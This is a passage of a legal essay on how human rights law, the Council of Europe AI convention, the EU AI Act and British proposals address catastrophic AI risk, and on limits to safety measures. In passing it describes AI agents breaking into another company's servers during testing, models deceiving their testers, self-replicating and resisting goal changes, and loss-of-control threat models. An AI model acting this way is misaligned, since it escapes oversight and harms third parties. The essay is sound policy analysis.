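The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception may matter more than the exclusion, because agents that can break into another company's servers during tests, as in the Hugging Face incident, can interfere with people's rights. Developers may not discover that a model has this ability until the tests are under way, so it would make sense to apply the convention from the start to tests of any model that might have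 dangerous abilities.

Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's main principles and obligations directly to private companies or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". The United States had resisted automatic coverage of companies during the negotiations. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the obligations through its AI Act to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. The declaration does not mention companies that only develop them.

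Article 16 is the most useful provision for addressing catastrophic risk. It requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, taking account of the severity and probability of harm. Monitoring must continue throughout a system's life, and parties must require testing before first use "where appropriate". These are familiar parts of due diligence, but the wording lets each government decide when testing is appropriate and who should do it.

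Under the last paragraph of Article 16, each party must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is only a duty to consider a ban, so a government that considered one and decided against it would have complied. The paragraph also refers to "uses", so it fits a ban on letting AI agents control a dam better than a ban on training a model that nobody has used yet.

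The convention does not specifically address extinction, and Druzin and colleagues criticise it for this omission. They also quote its explanatory report, according to which the negotiators deliberately kept the principles general so that parties could apply them flexibly. Article 16 leaves a party free to include extinction among the risks it assesses, but does not clearly oblige it to do so.

Enforcement is weak as well. Parties must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what they have done. No court enforces the treaty, and individuals cannot bring complaints under it.

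The convention is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. It then takes effect only after a further three months, so it could not have been in force in December 2026 even if four more signatories had ratified it in November.

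### Rating a frontier model with HUDERIA

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's committee on AI also adopted HUDERIA, a method for carrying out the kind of assessment that Article 16 requires. It covers the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments and companies may use HUDERIA but are not required to. The Council trains officials in the method and uses it in discussions with AI developers.

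Suppose a company has built a general-purpose model that can write software and run as a group of agents. It plans to sell the model to hospitals, water companies and benefits offices.

The assessment begins with a context-based risk analysis. The assessors describe the system and its purpose, look for risk factors in its design and in the places where customers will use it, and list the rights it could affect. They then decide how thorough the rest of the assessment must be, or whether the project should go ahead. This works well for a system that sorts benefit claims, but it is harder for a frontier model, because assessors must consider thousands of possible uses as well as risks that don't correspond to any particular use, such as escape from human control.

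The assessors next consult the people the system might affect, especially vulnerable groups. For the risk of extinction, they would have to consult independent experts instead, as under the UN Guiding Principles.

In the third step, they rate each possible harm on scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it affects), reversibility and probability. HUDERIA does not require a fixed formula for combining the ratings, but many organisations would use a simple scoring system. In the table below, each rating runs from 1 to 4, and a 4 for reversibility means nobody can undo the harm. A probability below 1% over the model's lifetime scores 1, one between 1% and 10% scores 2, and one above 50% scores 4. The final score is the sum of the first three ratings, multiplied by the probability rating. All the figures are invented.

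| Harm | People affected | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused benefits | 500,000 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Computer failure at a city's hospitals | 20,000 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| An attack with an AI-designed pathogen | 50 million | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Extinction through loss of control | Everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

Extinction ties for last place. If an assessor thought it had a 3% chance of happening, its score would rise only to 24, the same as a benefits error that officials could correct within weeks. Because the scale has a maximum, killing everyone scores the same as a terrible epidemic. The lowest probability band causes a similar problem, because a 0.9% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance both score 1.

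Using real numbers instead would produce the opposite mistake. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equals 8,000 expected deaths, far more than a hospital failure would cause. The result would then depend almost entirely on whether the assessors guessed one in a million or one in a billion, and they would have no data to help them choose.

It would be better to list these harms separately. For each harm that scores 4 on scale, scope and reversibility, assessors could ask whether there are plausible indications that it could happen and whether the developer has taken every reasonable precaution against it. This would be closer to the UN Guiding Principles, which rank harms by severity. It would also be compatible with Article 16, which requires states to consider severity and probability but doesn't require them to multiply the two.

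The last step is a mitigation plan. The developer should avoid the harm if possible, otherwise reduce it, and then restore or compensate the victims for whatever remains. The developer repeats the assessment when the model or its surroundings change. Extinction can only be avoided or made less likely, because no one would be left to compensate. A plan with modest precautions and generous compensation would be acceptable for errors in benefits decisions but useless for extinction.

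### Fundamental rights assessments in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act has two separate sets of rules that could bear on catastrophic risk, one of which uses the language of human rights. Article 27 requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a "high-risk" AI system. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who might be affected and how it might harm them, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

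Article 27 of the EU AI Act would require a city council to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using AI to help decide benefit claims. The council would not need one to use AI to manage the water supply, because the article expressly excludes critical infrastructure. Suppliers of AI for infrastructure have other safety duties under the Act, including risk management and human oversight. But it is strange that the one procedure named after fundamental rights omits the systems whose failure could most easily kill many people.

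The assessments were due to begin in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027. The organisations that use AI will have to carry them out, and they can rarely inspect the inner workings of the models they buy. This part of the Act therefore does little to protect against catastrophe.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The other set of rules applies to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add others. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide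 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The UN Human Rights Committee uses almost the same phrase for threats to life. Druzin and colleagues write that the Act addresses the danger of AI escaping human control only by requiring that people be able to switch off high-risk systems. They overlook recital 110 in the Act's preamble, which mentions problems of control, models that copy themselves, and help with biological and chemical weapons. The preamble does not impose duties, but it shows which risks the legislators had in mind.

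The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in July 2025, a few months after their article, is much more specific. It names four systemic risks that developers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The Code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, including a model's deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.

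A developer that signs the Code must write a safety framework in which it defines levels of risk for each danger and specifies in advance which levels it will accept. It must test the model and proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or no suitable evaluators are available. If a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to send the AI Office a first report. It has five days after a serious cybersecurity breach and ten after a death.

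OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in another way that it complies.

The main weakness is that the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires the developer to give reasons for its decision, and the AI Office can challenge it, but there is no official limit like those the British safety regulator applies to factories. Two companies could estimate the same chance of losing control of their models, and one could stop while the other went ahead. It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to a model that a company never puts on the EU market. An American developer could use such a model only internally, where loss of control is just as possible.

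### Whether the systemic-risk rules are human rights law

Lawyers would usually describe the AI Act as product regulation. The EU adopted it mainly under its power to create a common market, and most of it sets the conditions on which companies may sell AI. The systemic-risk rules also give individuals few rights to enforce. Companies that build products on a model have a specific right to complain to the AI Office about its developer, but the Act creates no comparable right for people the model might kill.

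In substance, though, these rules do much of what the right to life requires of a state. They make companies look for dangers to life, reduce them, and report accidents to a public authority that can impose penalties. The regulations on rubbish tips that Turkey failed to enforce in Öneryıldız were not human rights law either, but the Strasbourg court considered whether they protected people, and it would presumably assess the AI Act in the same way. The EU has also connected the Act to human rights law by promising to carry out the Framework Convention through it.

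The label still has some practical importance. Legislators can repeal or delay a product rule when they change their minds about the market, as the EU did when it postponed the fundamental rights assessments. If 27 states also rely on the rule to meet their duty to protect life, they would need to replace it with something about as effective. A claimant could make that argument in Strasbourg against any of the 27, though not against the EU itself.

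The Act also leaves out systems built or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The right to life has no such exception, so a government could not rely on the Act to show that it had addressed the dangers from its own armed forces' AI systems.

### The Joint Committee's call for a British AI law

The United Kingdom has no comparable statute. Its Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of members from both houses of Parliament, spent more than a year examining whether existing law protects people from AI and concluded that it does not. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) has three main subjects, which are discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, but not the right to life. Its examples include sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places.

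Even so, the report recommends that Parliament prohibit the development and provision of very powerful AI that risks causing widespread and very serious harm (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The Committee gives artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples, and includes in the harm "the capacity to evade effective human control". A public consultation would settle the exact list of prohibited practices.

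This goes further than any human rights judgment. The Committee justifies the ban by citing "very serious human rights risks", but in the passage that Rijo quotes it does not say how likely the harm must be or who would decide whether a model can evade control. The sentence can be read as banning all artificial general intelligence or only the dangerous kind. The Committee gave the proposal little publicity. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), mentions subliminal techniques and the misuse of biometric data as practices that could be banned, but does not mention superintelligence.

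Some members had clearly been considering the risk of extinction for some time. Alton (2025), in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, recalls chairing a session at which he quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warning of existential threats. The Committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has also introduced a separate bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills, which do not come from the government, very rarely become law.

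The Committee's less dramatic proposals would probably do more to satisfy the duty to protect life. British regulators currently cannot test a model before its release or block the release. The AI Security Institute, which produced the worrying results on GPT-6 Astra, depends on developers' cooperation and, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, cannot demand access to a model before or after deployment. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that the Committee wants to require developers of powerful models to submit them to the Institute for testing. A new regulator would approve high-risk systems in advance and could order companies to withdraw dangerous ones. The Committee also wants a timetable for ratifying the Framework Convention.

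Sobel said that no approach to AI anywhere in the world was "fit for purpose". This is rather harsh on the EU, whose rules on loss of control are more detailed than anything now in British law.

The government missed its 14 November deadline to respond. When it replied, it did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or legal powers for the Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. It said only that it would keep the existing framework under review.

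At about the same time, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes his plan for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under the plan, humans would always keep control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how companies manage the risks. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help.

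These statements could be used against the government in court, because it cannot easily claim ignorance of a danger that its prime minister has described in public. The government could reply that it may choose how to meet its duty, and that voluntary testing has worked because the leading companies cooperate. That defence would be reasonable as long as none of those companies refused.

### How the rules compare with the case law

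The table compares the rules with the seven measures that the case law supports to varying degrees. It shows the position at the end of 2026, except that the Framework Convention is not in force and is included as if it were.

| Measure | Framework Convention | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Not required | None, but developers must notify the Commission of the largest models | None |
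| Independent testing before release | Testing "where appropriate", with no rule on who does it | Required, normally with outside evaluators for signatories of the Code | Voluntary |
| Security | Left to each party | Required | No special duty for frontier models |
| Incident reporting | Parties must have harm documented, but not reported | Required, with deadlines in the Code | No special duty for frontier models |
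| Emergency plans | Not mentioned | Mostly left to other laws on infrastructure | Left to general emergency law |
| Public information | General duty of transparency | Limited, since most reports go only to the AI Office | Depends on what companies and the Institute publish |
| Investigation | Oversight bodies, with details left to each party | The Commission can demand documents and examine models | No power to demand access to a model |

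The EU's rules come closest to putting the duty into practice. Their lack of a licensing requirement is probably not a serious defect, because Budayeva lets a state use an equivalent measure and the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. Their limited provision for informing the public is harder to defend, since the Strasbourg court has insisted on public information for nearly thirty years. Publishing a summary of each model's main dangers would be a small burden for the companies. Much will also depend on enforcement. A court would look at whether the Commission uses its power to fine, which it has had for only a few months.

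A party could comply with the Framework Convention while doing very little about frontier models, so compliance alone would not fulfil the duty. The Convention is more useful as evidence, because a government that has agreed to identify and mitigate the risks of AI can hardly argue that doing so would be an impossible burden.

The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no federal statute like the EU's. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, but President Trump revoked it. California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from AI in 2024. The state passed a milder law in 2025, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious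 injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The ICCPR extends to every part of a federal state, so the American government could count this law towards meeting its own duty. But the law does not require outside testing, and California cannot block a model's release on the grounds that the developer's safety framework is inadequate.

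## When safety measures themselves restrict rights

A government that went much further than these rules, for example by banning the publication of powerful models or monitoring what people ask them, would restrict some rights to protect life. Human rights law allows this within limits, but a few rights have no exceptions. In Gäfgen v Germany (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that German police had violated the ban on inhuman treatment by threatening a kidnapper with torture, although they hoped to save a boy's life. Most of the rights that AI safety measures affect do allow exceptions.

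### The test for a restriction

A court that hears a complaint about a restriction asks four questions:

- Does a law authorise it, in terms clear enough for people to foresee its effects and without giving officials unlimited discretion?
- Does it pursue a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or other people's rights?
- Is it necessary, meaning that there is a pressing need for it and no milder measure would achieve the same end?
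- Is it proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify the harm to people's rights?

The European Court of Human Rights considered these questions in March 2022 in *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland*, a case about a COVID-19 ban on demonstrations. The UN Human Rights Committee applies much the same test to restrictions on free expression. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Human Rights Committee*, a restriction must have a basis in law, serve one of the grounds listed in the ICCPR, and be necessary and proportionate. One of these grounds is respect for the rights of others, which the Committee takes to include human rights in general. A law that protects people's lives from AI therefore has a legitimate aim.

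The requirement that the law be clear may be harder to meet. The British parliamentary committee's proposed ban would cover AI with "the capacity to evade effective human control", but a researcher could hardly know in advance whether her model had that capacity. A ban that took effect at a stated amount of computing power, or after a model failed a specified test, would be much easier to defend in court.

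### The right to science

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. It also obliges states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs.

*General comment No. 25* (2020) interprets the right to benefit from science as including a right to take part in it. The comment was issued by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the independent experts who monitor the covenant. It says that researchers should be free to choose their aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad and, in principle, publish their results. A state may limit these freedoms only by law, to promote the general welfare in a democratic society, and by the least restrictive means. Limits on the content of research need an especially strict justification. The comment applies this even to drug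 control treaties, which it criticises for obstructing research on the medical uses of cannabis.

The general comment also calls for precaution where a policy may cause unacceptable harm, such as harm that threatens human life or is "serious and effectively irreversible". To reconcile this with freedom of research, the committee applies precaution more broadly to the uses of science than to research itself. In controversial cases, it wants governments to make the risks public so that society can decide whether to accept them.

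This distinction suits frontier AI less well than gene editing, where scientists can study a technique in a laboratory for years before doctors use it on patients. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did their damage while OpenAI was training and testing them, so a government has a good argument for treating the most dangerous training runs as a use of science.

Secrecy also weakens the companies' claim to scientific freedom. The committee uses a UNESCO definition of science that includes sharing findings and having other scientists review them. A university team that publishes its model seems to fit this definition better than a company that reveals almost nothing about its training methods. But the committee accepts that companies do a great deal of scientific research, and patients who might benefit from a secret model have rights too.

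### Four measures

| Measure | Main rights it restricts | Where those rights appear |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing model weights or dangerous research | Expression, science | Article 19 ICCPR, Article 10 ECHR, Article 15 of the economic and social covenant |
| Monitoring of users and computing power | Privacy | Article 17 ICCPR, Article 8 ECHR |
| Licence or moratorium on training | Property, science | Article 1 of the first protocol to the ECHR, Article 15 of the economic and social covenant |
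| Denial of access to other countries | Science, equality, development | Articles 2 and 15 of the economic and social covenant, 1986 UN Declaration on the Right to Development |

A ban on publishing model weights would restrict the right to science, because researchers need published weights to study how models work. It may also restrict freedom of expression. Whether weights count as expression is debatable, since nobody can read them, but the ICCPR protects information of all kinds in any medium, and an American appeals court held in 2000 that the US constitution protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

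A narrow ban on publishing model weights would probably pass the test. For example, it might cover only models that evaluations had shown to give substantial help with making a pathogen, and last until the developer removed that ability. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a strong reason to act before publication. A court would still ask whether a milder measure would be enough, such as letting approved researchers use the model on the developer's own computers. A ban on publishing the weights of every large model would be much harder to justify.

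The closest precedent for restricting AI research papers is a dispute about bird flu. In 2011 two teams, one of them Dutch, reported changes that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the details, but in 2012 it supported publication of revised versions, which appeared in full. The Dutch government also insisted that the Dutch team obtain an export licence before submitting its paper. A court upheld this in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether the government could require a licence. A paper on how AI models deceive their testers may help other developers prevent the deception, so a government would need to show that suppressing the paper made people safer.

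Monitoring computing power is a fairly mild measure. A government could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. This would affect few customers, most of them businesses, and reveal little about anyone's private life.

Monitoring chatbot conversations can intrude on privacy because people use chatbots to discuss their illnesses, marriages and politics. Suppose a state required companies to scan a billion conversations a day, ten of which concerned a biological weapon. A filter that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless conversations would also produce about 100,000 false alarms a day. A false alarm does the user little harm if the filter only blocks an answer, but she may stop asking medical questions if it sends her name to the police.

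In Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom (2021), the Strasbourg court allowed bulk interception of communications in principle, but required independent authorisation at the start, supervision during the operation and review afterwards. It found a violation partly because a minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the British programme. In Podchasov v Russia (2024), it held that Russia could not require a messaging service to help decrypt users' messages, because this would weaken security for everyone. A state could therefore probably require companies to block dangerous requests and report serious, well-supported cases, but could hardly justify giving the police access to every conversation.

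Requiring a licence to train AI models is an ordinary way of controlling how people use their property, and the European Court of Human Rights gives states wide discretion over such controls. In O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development v Ireland (2018), a company lost income because Ireland temporarily banned fishing for young mussels in a protected harbour. The Court found no violation of the company's property rights, partly because a business in that position should have known that restrictions were possible. AI companies that have asked for regulation would find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen it.

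A moratorium is harder to justify the longer it lasts and the more it covers. A six-month halt to training above a stated size, while inspectors checked how companies contained their agents, would be comparable to the Irish ban. An indefinite halt to all AI development would also stop medical research with no known connection to the danger, and a court would ask why the government hadn't exempted it. Although the Framework Convention requires parties to assess the need for a moratorium, any moratorium would still have to pass this test.

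The fourth measure is to keep advanced chips or models from other countries. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A broader rule issued in January 2025 would have exempted 18 allies and capped exports to most other countries, but the government withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says in general comment 25 that obstacles to cooperation between scientists must meet the same conditions as other limits on the right to science. It also says that rich countries should share the benefits of science with developing ones. But it wants international agreements to prevent the most acute risks from dangerous technologies, so the covenant doesn't require states to export every technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty combines these aims for nuclear technology, since states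 that renounce nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. A similar agreement on AI could give a country medical and agricultural models while withholding those useful for cyberattacks.

A legal challenge to export controls would face serious obstacles. The United States is not a party to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and it cast the only vote against the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, which is not binding. In 2021 the International Court of Justice held that treating people differently because of their current nationality is not in itself racial discrimination under the UN treaty on that subject. The objection to export controls is still serious, because a country that cannot buy the chips gets few of the benefits of frontier AI but would share in any catastrophe.

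### When the feared harm is extinction

The proportionality test is weak when a government says it is preventing human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, a surveillance programme that lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten million would save 800 lives on average. A government could use this figure to justify jailing dozens of researchers who had done nothing dangerous. If it also counted people who might be born in the future, almost any restriction would look proportionate.

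One answer is that such tiny probabilities can support opposite conclusions. The same programme might raise the chance of permanent tyranny, which is also an existential catastrophe, by one in ten million. A court that accepted one guess without evidence would have no good reason to reject the other.

Courts can also compare a measure with the next less restrictive one rather than with doing nothing. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% without regulation, 0.4% with strict testing and containment, and 0.3% with a moratorium. Courts should then credit the moratorium only with the 0.1 percentage point reduction beyond what testing and containment achieve. That reduction would still save 8 million lives on average, so the comparison alone would not stop a government determined to impose a moratorium.

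Requiring evidence is the stronger safeguard. Expert estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of hundreds, so no government could show that a moratorium would remove that last 0.1 point of risk. A court can apply the precautionary principle when deciding whether a danger exists and still require evidence that the measure would reduce it and that milder measures would not be enough. A government could probably provide such evidence for containing AI agents during tests, because engineers can see whether the barriers hold. Providing it for reading everyone's messages would be much harder.

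Time limits and independent review are useful because they make a government justify its measure again as scientists learn more. They are less useful when the evidence is secret. A government might tell judges that a classified test had shown a model to be extremely dangerous, and few judges would want to reject that claim if being wrong could lead to human extinction. Judges could appoint independent experts with security clearance, but those experts might well depend on the government or the companies for work.

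These safeguards are probably sufficient against measures that are clearly broader than necessary. They are weaker when a government has tried milder measures, says they failed, and does not share its evidence with anyone outside government.

### Restrictions during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest experience courts have of sweeping restrictions against a danger scientists did not yet understand. Switzerland banned public events from 17 March to 30 May 2020, and anyone who deliberately broke the ban risked up to three years in prison. A Geneva trade union association had to abandon its May Day demonstration.

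In the 2022 judgment, the Strasbourg judges accepted that Switzerland had to act quickly on limited information and had a duty to protect life. But they found, by four votes to three, that the ban violated freedom of assembly. The government had not explained why hundreds of people could work together in a factory when an outdoor demonstration was illegal even with health precautions. No Swiss court had examined whether the ban was proportionate, and the judges thought such a review was especially important because parliament had had little time for debate.

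The judgment never became final. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *COVID-19 health crisis* (2024) explains that a larger panel rejected the complaint in November 2023, by 12 votes to 5, because the association had not first taken its case to the Swiss courts. The 2022 reasoning is therefore useful as an illustration but has little legal authority.

Later cases suggest that a government has more freedom early in a crisis than once the facts are clearer. In 2024 the Court found that Spain had not violated freedom of assembly by banning a May Day motorcade during the 2020 lockdown. By contrast, PILA's *ECtHR rules Russia violated freedom of expression and freedom of assembly rights* (2025) describes a ruling in favour of people Russia had penalised for solo or static protests in May and June 2020. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grigoryeva and Others v. Russia* (2026) again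 allowed the authorities wide discretion over the health crisis, but found a violation because Russia had not justified continuing to ban every form of public protest after shopping centres and entertainment venues had reopened in the regions concerned.

By the same reasoning, a government might be able to halt a type of AI training immediately after a serious accident, before anyone knows the cause. It would then have to ease the restriction as investigators learned more. It would also need a good reason to stop a university's research while letting a large company run equally risky experiments.

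Restrictions on AI would be harder to relax than pandemic restrictions. Health ministries could count infections and ease their rules when the numbers fell. But if a country restricted AI for five years and no catastrophe occurred, supporters and critics would disagree about whether the restrictions had worked or there had never been a danger. A sensible law would therefore specify in advance what evidence would end the restrictions, such as reliable tests of whether agents obey a shutdown command.

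The cases also show how slow judicial review can be. The people in Grigoryeva had planned protests in 2020 and 2021 and won their case in April 2026. A small AI company under an unlawful moratorium would probably go bankrupt long before the end of a similar wait for a ruling.

### Suspending rights in an emergency

In some emergencies, a state can go beyond ordinary restrictions and temporarily suspend some of its obligations, which is called derogation. Article 4 of the ICCPR allows this when a public emergency "threatens the life of the nation", and Article 15 of the ECHR has a similar rule that also mentions war. The measures must be strictly required by the situation, and the government must notify the other parties through the UN or the Council of Europe. A state may never suspend the ban on torture or, outside war, the right to life.

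The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) requires emergency measures to be exceptional and temporary. The Committee says that not every catastrophe qualifies as an emergency, and that even after a major industrial accident, ordinary limits on movement and assembly are generally enough. In its *Statement on derogations from the Covenant in connection with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the Committee repeated the point about ordinary limits and asked states to replace bans with milder rules where possible. Ten members of the Council of Europe notified derogations from the ECHR because of the pandemic, but Switzerland and most others did not.

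A long-term AI danger fits these rules poorly because the emergency has to be actual or imminent, and most experts do not claim that extinction is imminent. It would also be hard to say when the emergency was over. The European Court of Human Rights is more flexible about duration than the UN Human Rights Committee. In A and Others v United Kingdom (2009), it accepted that an emergency may last for years, and that Britain did not have to wait for a terrorist attack before derogating. But Britain had intelligence about people who wanted to carry out such attacks. It still lost the case because it had detained only foreign suspects without trial, although some British citizens posed the same threat.

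Derogation would also add little that AI safety requires. States can already restrict expression, privacy and property through the ordinary test. They could not use derogation to suspend the right to science, because the economic and social covenant has no derogation clause. Derogation would mainly make it easier to detain people without charge, which hardly anyone proposes as an AI safety measure.

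If AI agents were actually disabling hospitals and power stations across a country, the government could plausibly declare an emergency for as long as the attack lasted. The CCPR Centre, an organisation that works on the ICCPR, points out that derogation gives a state more flexibility but also invites closer international scrutiny. That scrutiny is an advantage of an open declaration over restrictions that accumulate quietly.

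### Surveillance and concentration of power

Some critics fear that governments will use existential risk as a pretext for powers they could not otherwise obtain. They can point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers what survival would require if a technology let small groups destroy civilisation. He describes a possible society in which everyone constantly wears cameras and microphones. He suggests that survival might require this surveillance, but he also presents it as seriously dangerous and does not propose it as a policy for today.

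Recent emergencies give these critics reason for concern. Stoyanova (2025), a law professor, writes in *Review of Covid-19 measures by the European Court of Human Rights* that the pandemic showed how broad European states' powers are. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency to fight terrorism, and within weeks officials used it to confine climate activists to their homes during a UN conference. Parliament extended the emergency six times, then moved several of the powers into ordinary law in 2017.

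Others worry more about companies. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They prefer strengthening society's defences, for example through better cybersecurity.

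Some safety rules could benefit existing AI companies. A ban on publishing weights removes free competitors to the models they sell, and a moratorium lets whoever is ahead stay ahead. A licence that costs $10 million is a small expense for Google but could stop a new company from starting.

However, a rule may be necessary even if large companies profit from it, just as hygiene rules for restaurants are useful even if chains can comply more cheaply. Leaving AI unregulated would not prevent concentration either. The Institute for Human Rights and Business complains in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that a few companies already control the essential infrastructure, but still wants binding safeguards, including independent audits and agreed conditions for pausing deployment, partly because voluntary self-regulation leaves too much to those companies.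 Many safety rules also apply only to the biggest developers. California's law, for example, reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The critics are right about broad surveillance and permanent bans, but their argument is much weaker against testing frontier models or requiring companies to contain their agents. Governments could address part of the concern by giving licensing to a body independent of both ministers and the industry, publishing its criteria and charging fees that rise with a company's size. A moratorium that stopped universities and private companies but exempted the army's contractors would leave much of the danger in place and give the government sole control of the most powerful AI.

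## Where a claim can be brought, with a worked example

A company put out of business by an unlawful moratorium can easily show a court what it has lost and who is responsible. People whom a government has failed to protect from AI are in a weaker position, particularly if the catastrophe they fear has not happened. Druzin and colleagues write that if an obligation to regulate AI exists, "the basic legal framework would be in place" to deal with the danger. But someone must also be able to bring a claim under that framework. As of the end of 2026, no human rights court or committee is known to have a pending case about catastrophic AI risk.

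### The forums

| Forum | Who can start | National courts first? | Usual time | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National courts | Depends on the country | Not applicable | Months to several years | Binding orders |
| European Court of Human Rights | Victims, and other member states | Yes, then within four months | Three years or more | Binding judgment, sometimes compensation |
| UN Human Rights Committee, complaints | Individual victims, if the state allows complaints | Yes | Three years or more | Findings that are not binding |
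| UN Human Rights Committee, periodic review | The Committee itself, though any organisation can send it information | No | About every eight years | Recommendations |
| Inter-American Commission and Court | Individuals and organisations petition the Commission, which can take some cases to the Court | Yes | Often more than five years | Recommendations from the Commission, binding judgments from the Court |
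| Human Rights Council's peer review | Other governments, though any organisation can send information | No | About every five years | Recommendations that the state may refuse |
| Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice | The UN General Assembly, the Security Council and some UN agencies | No | About two years | An authoritative answer that is not binding |

A claimant doesn't have to try national courts that clearly could not help her, but she has to show that they could not. A case can also take much longer. The applicants in Cannavacciuolo, the case about toxic waste near Naples, first applied to Strasbourg in 2014 and won in January 2025.

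The two review procedures are cheap and do not require a victim. In the peer review, governments question each other about their human rights records. The Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) lists 13 states, including Australia, whose reviews the Council completed in June and July. An association could ask a friendly government to recommend that Britain give its AI Security Institute legal powers. Britain could refuse, but it would have to do so publicly. The procedure also depends on states taking part, and the United States did not attend its review in November 2025.

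### Individuals and associations in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights does not accept an *actio popularis*, a case that someone brings for the general public without being personally affected. In KlimaSeniorinnen, this rule was the main obstacle for the applicants, an association of older Swiss women and four of its members.

The four women lost on this point. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024) requires an individual to be highly exposed to the effects of climate change and to have a pressing need for individual protection. The judges called this threshold "especially high". Three of the women had described how heatwaves affected their health, but the judges thought reasonable precautions could relieve their symptoms. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat. It was not enough that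 older women as a group are especially vulnerable.

An individual who feared extinction through AI would have a weaker claim, because she would be no more exposed than anyone else. The judges refused to grant victim status to everyone with a legitimate interest in ending the danger, since this "could cover virtually anybody". *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* concludes that the judgment effectively excludes individuals.

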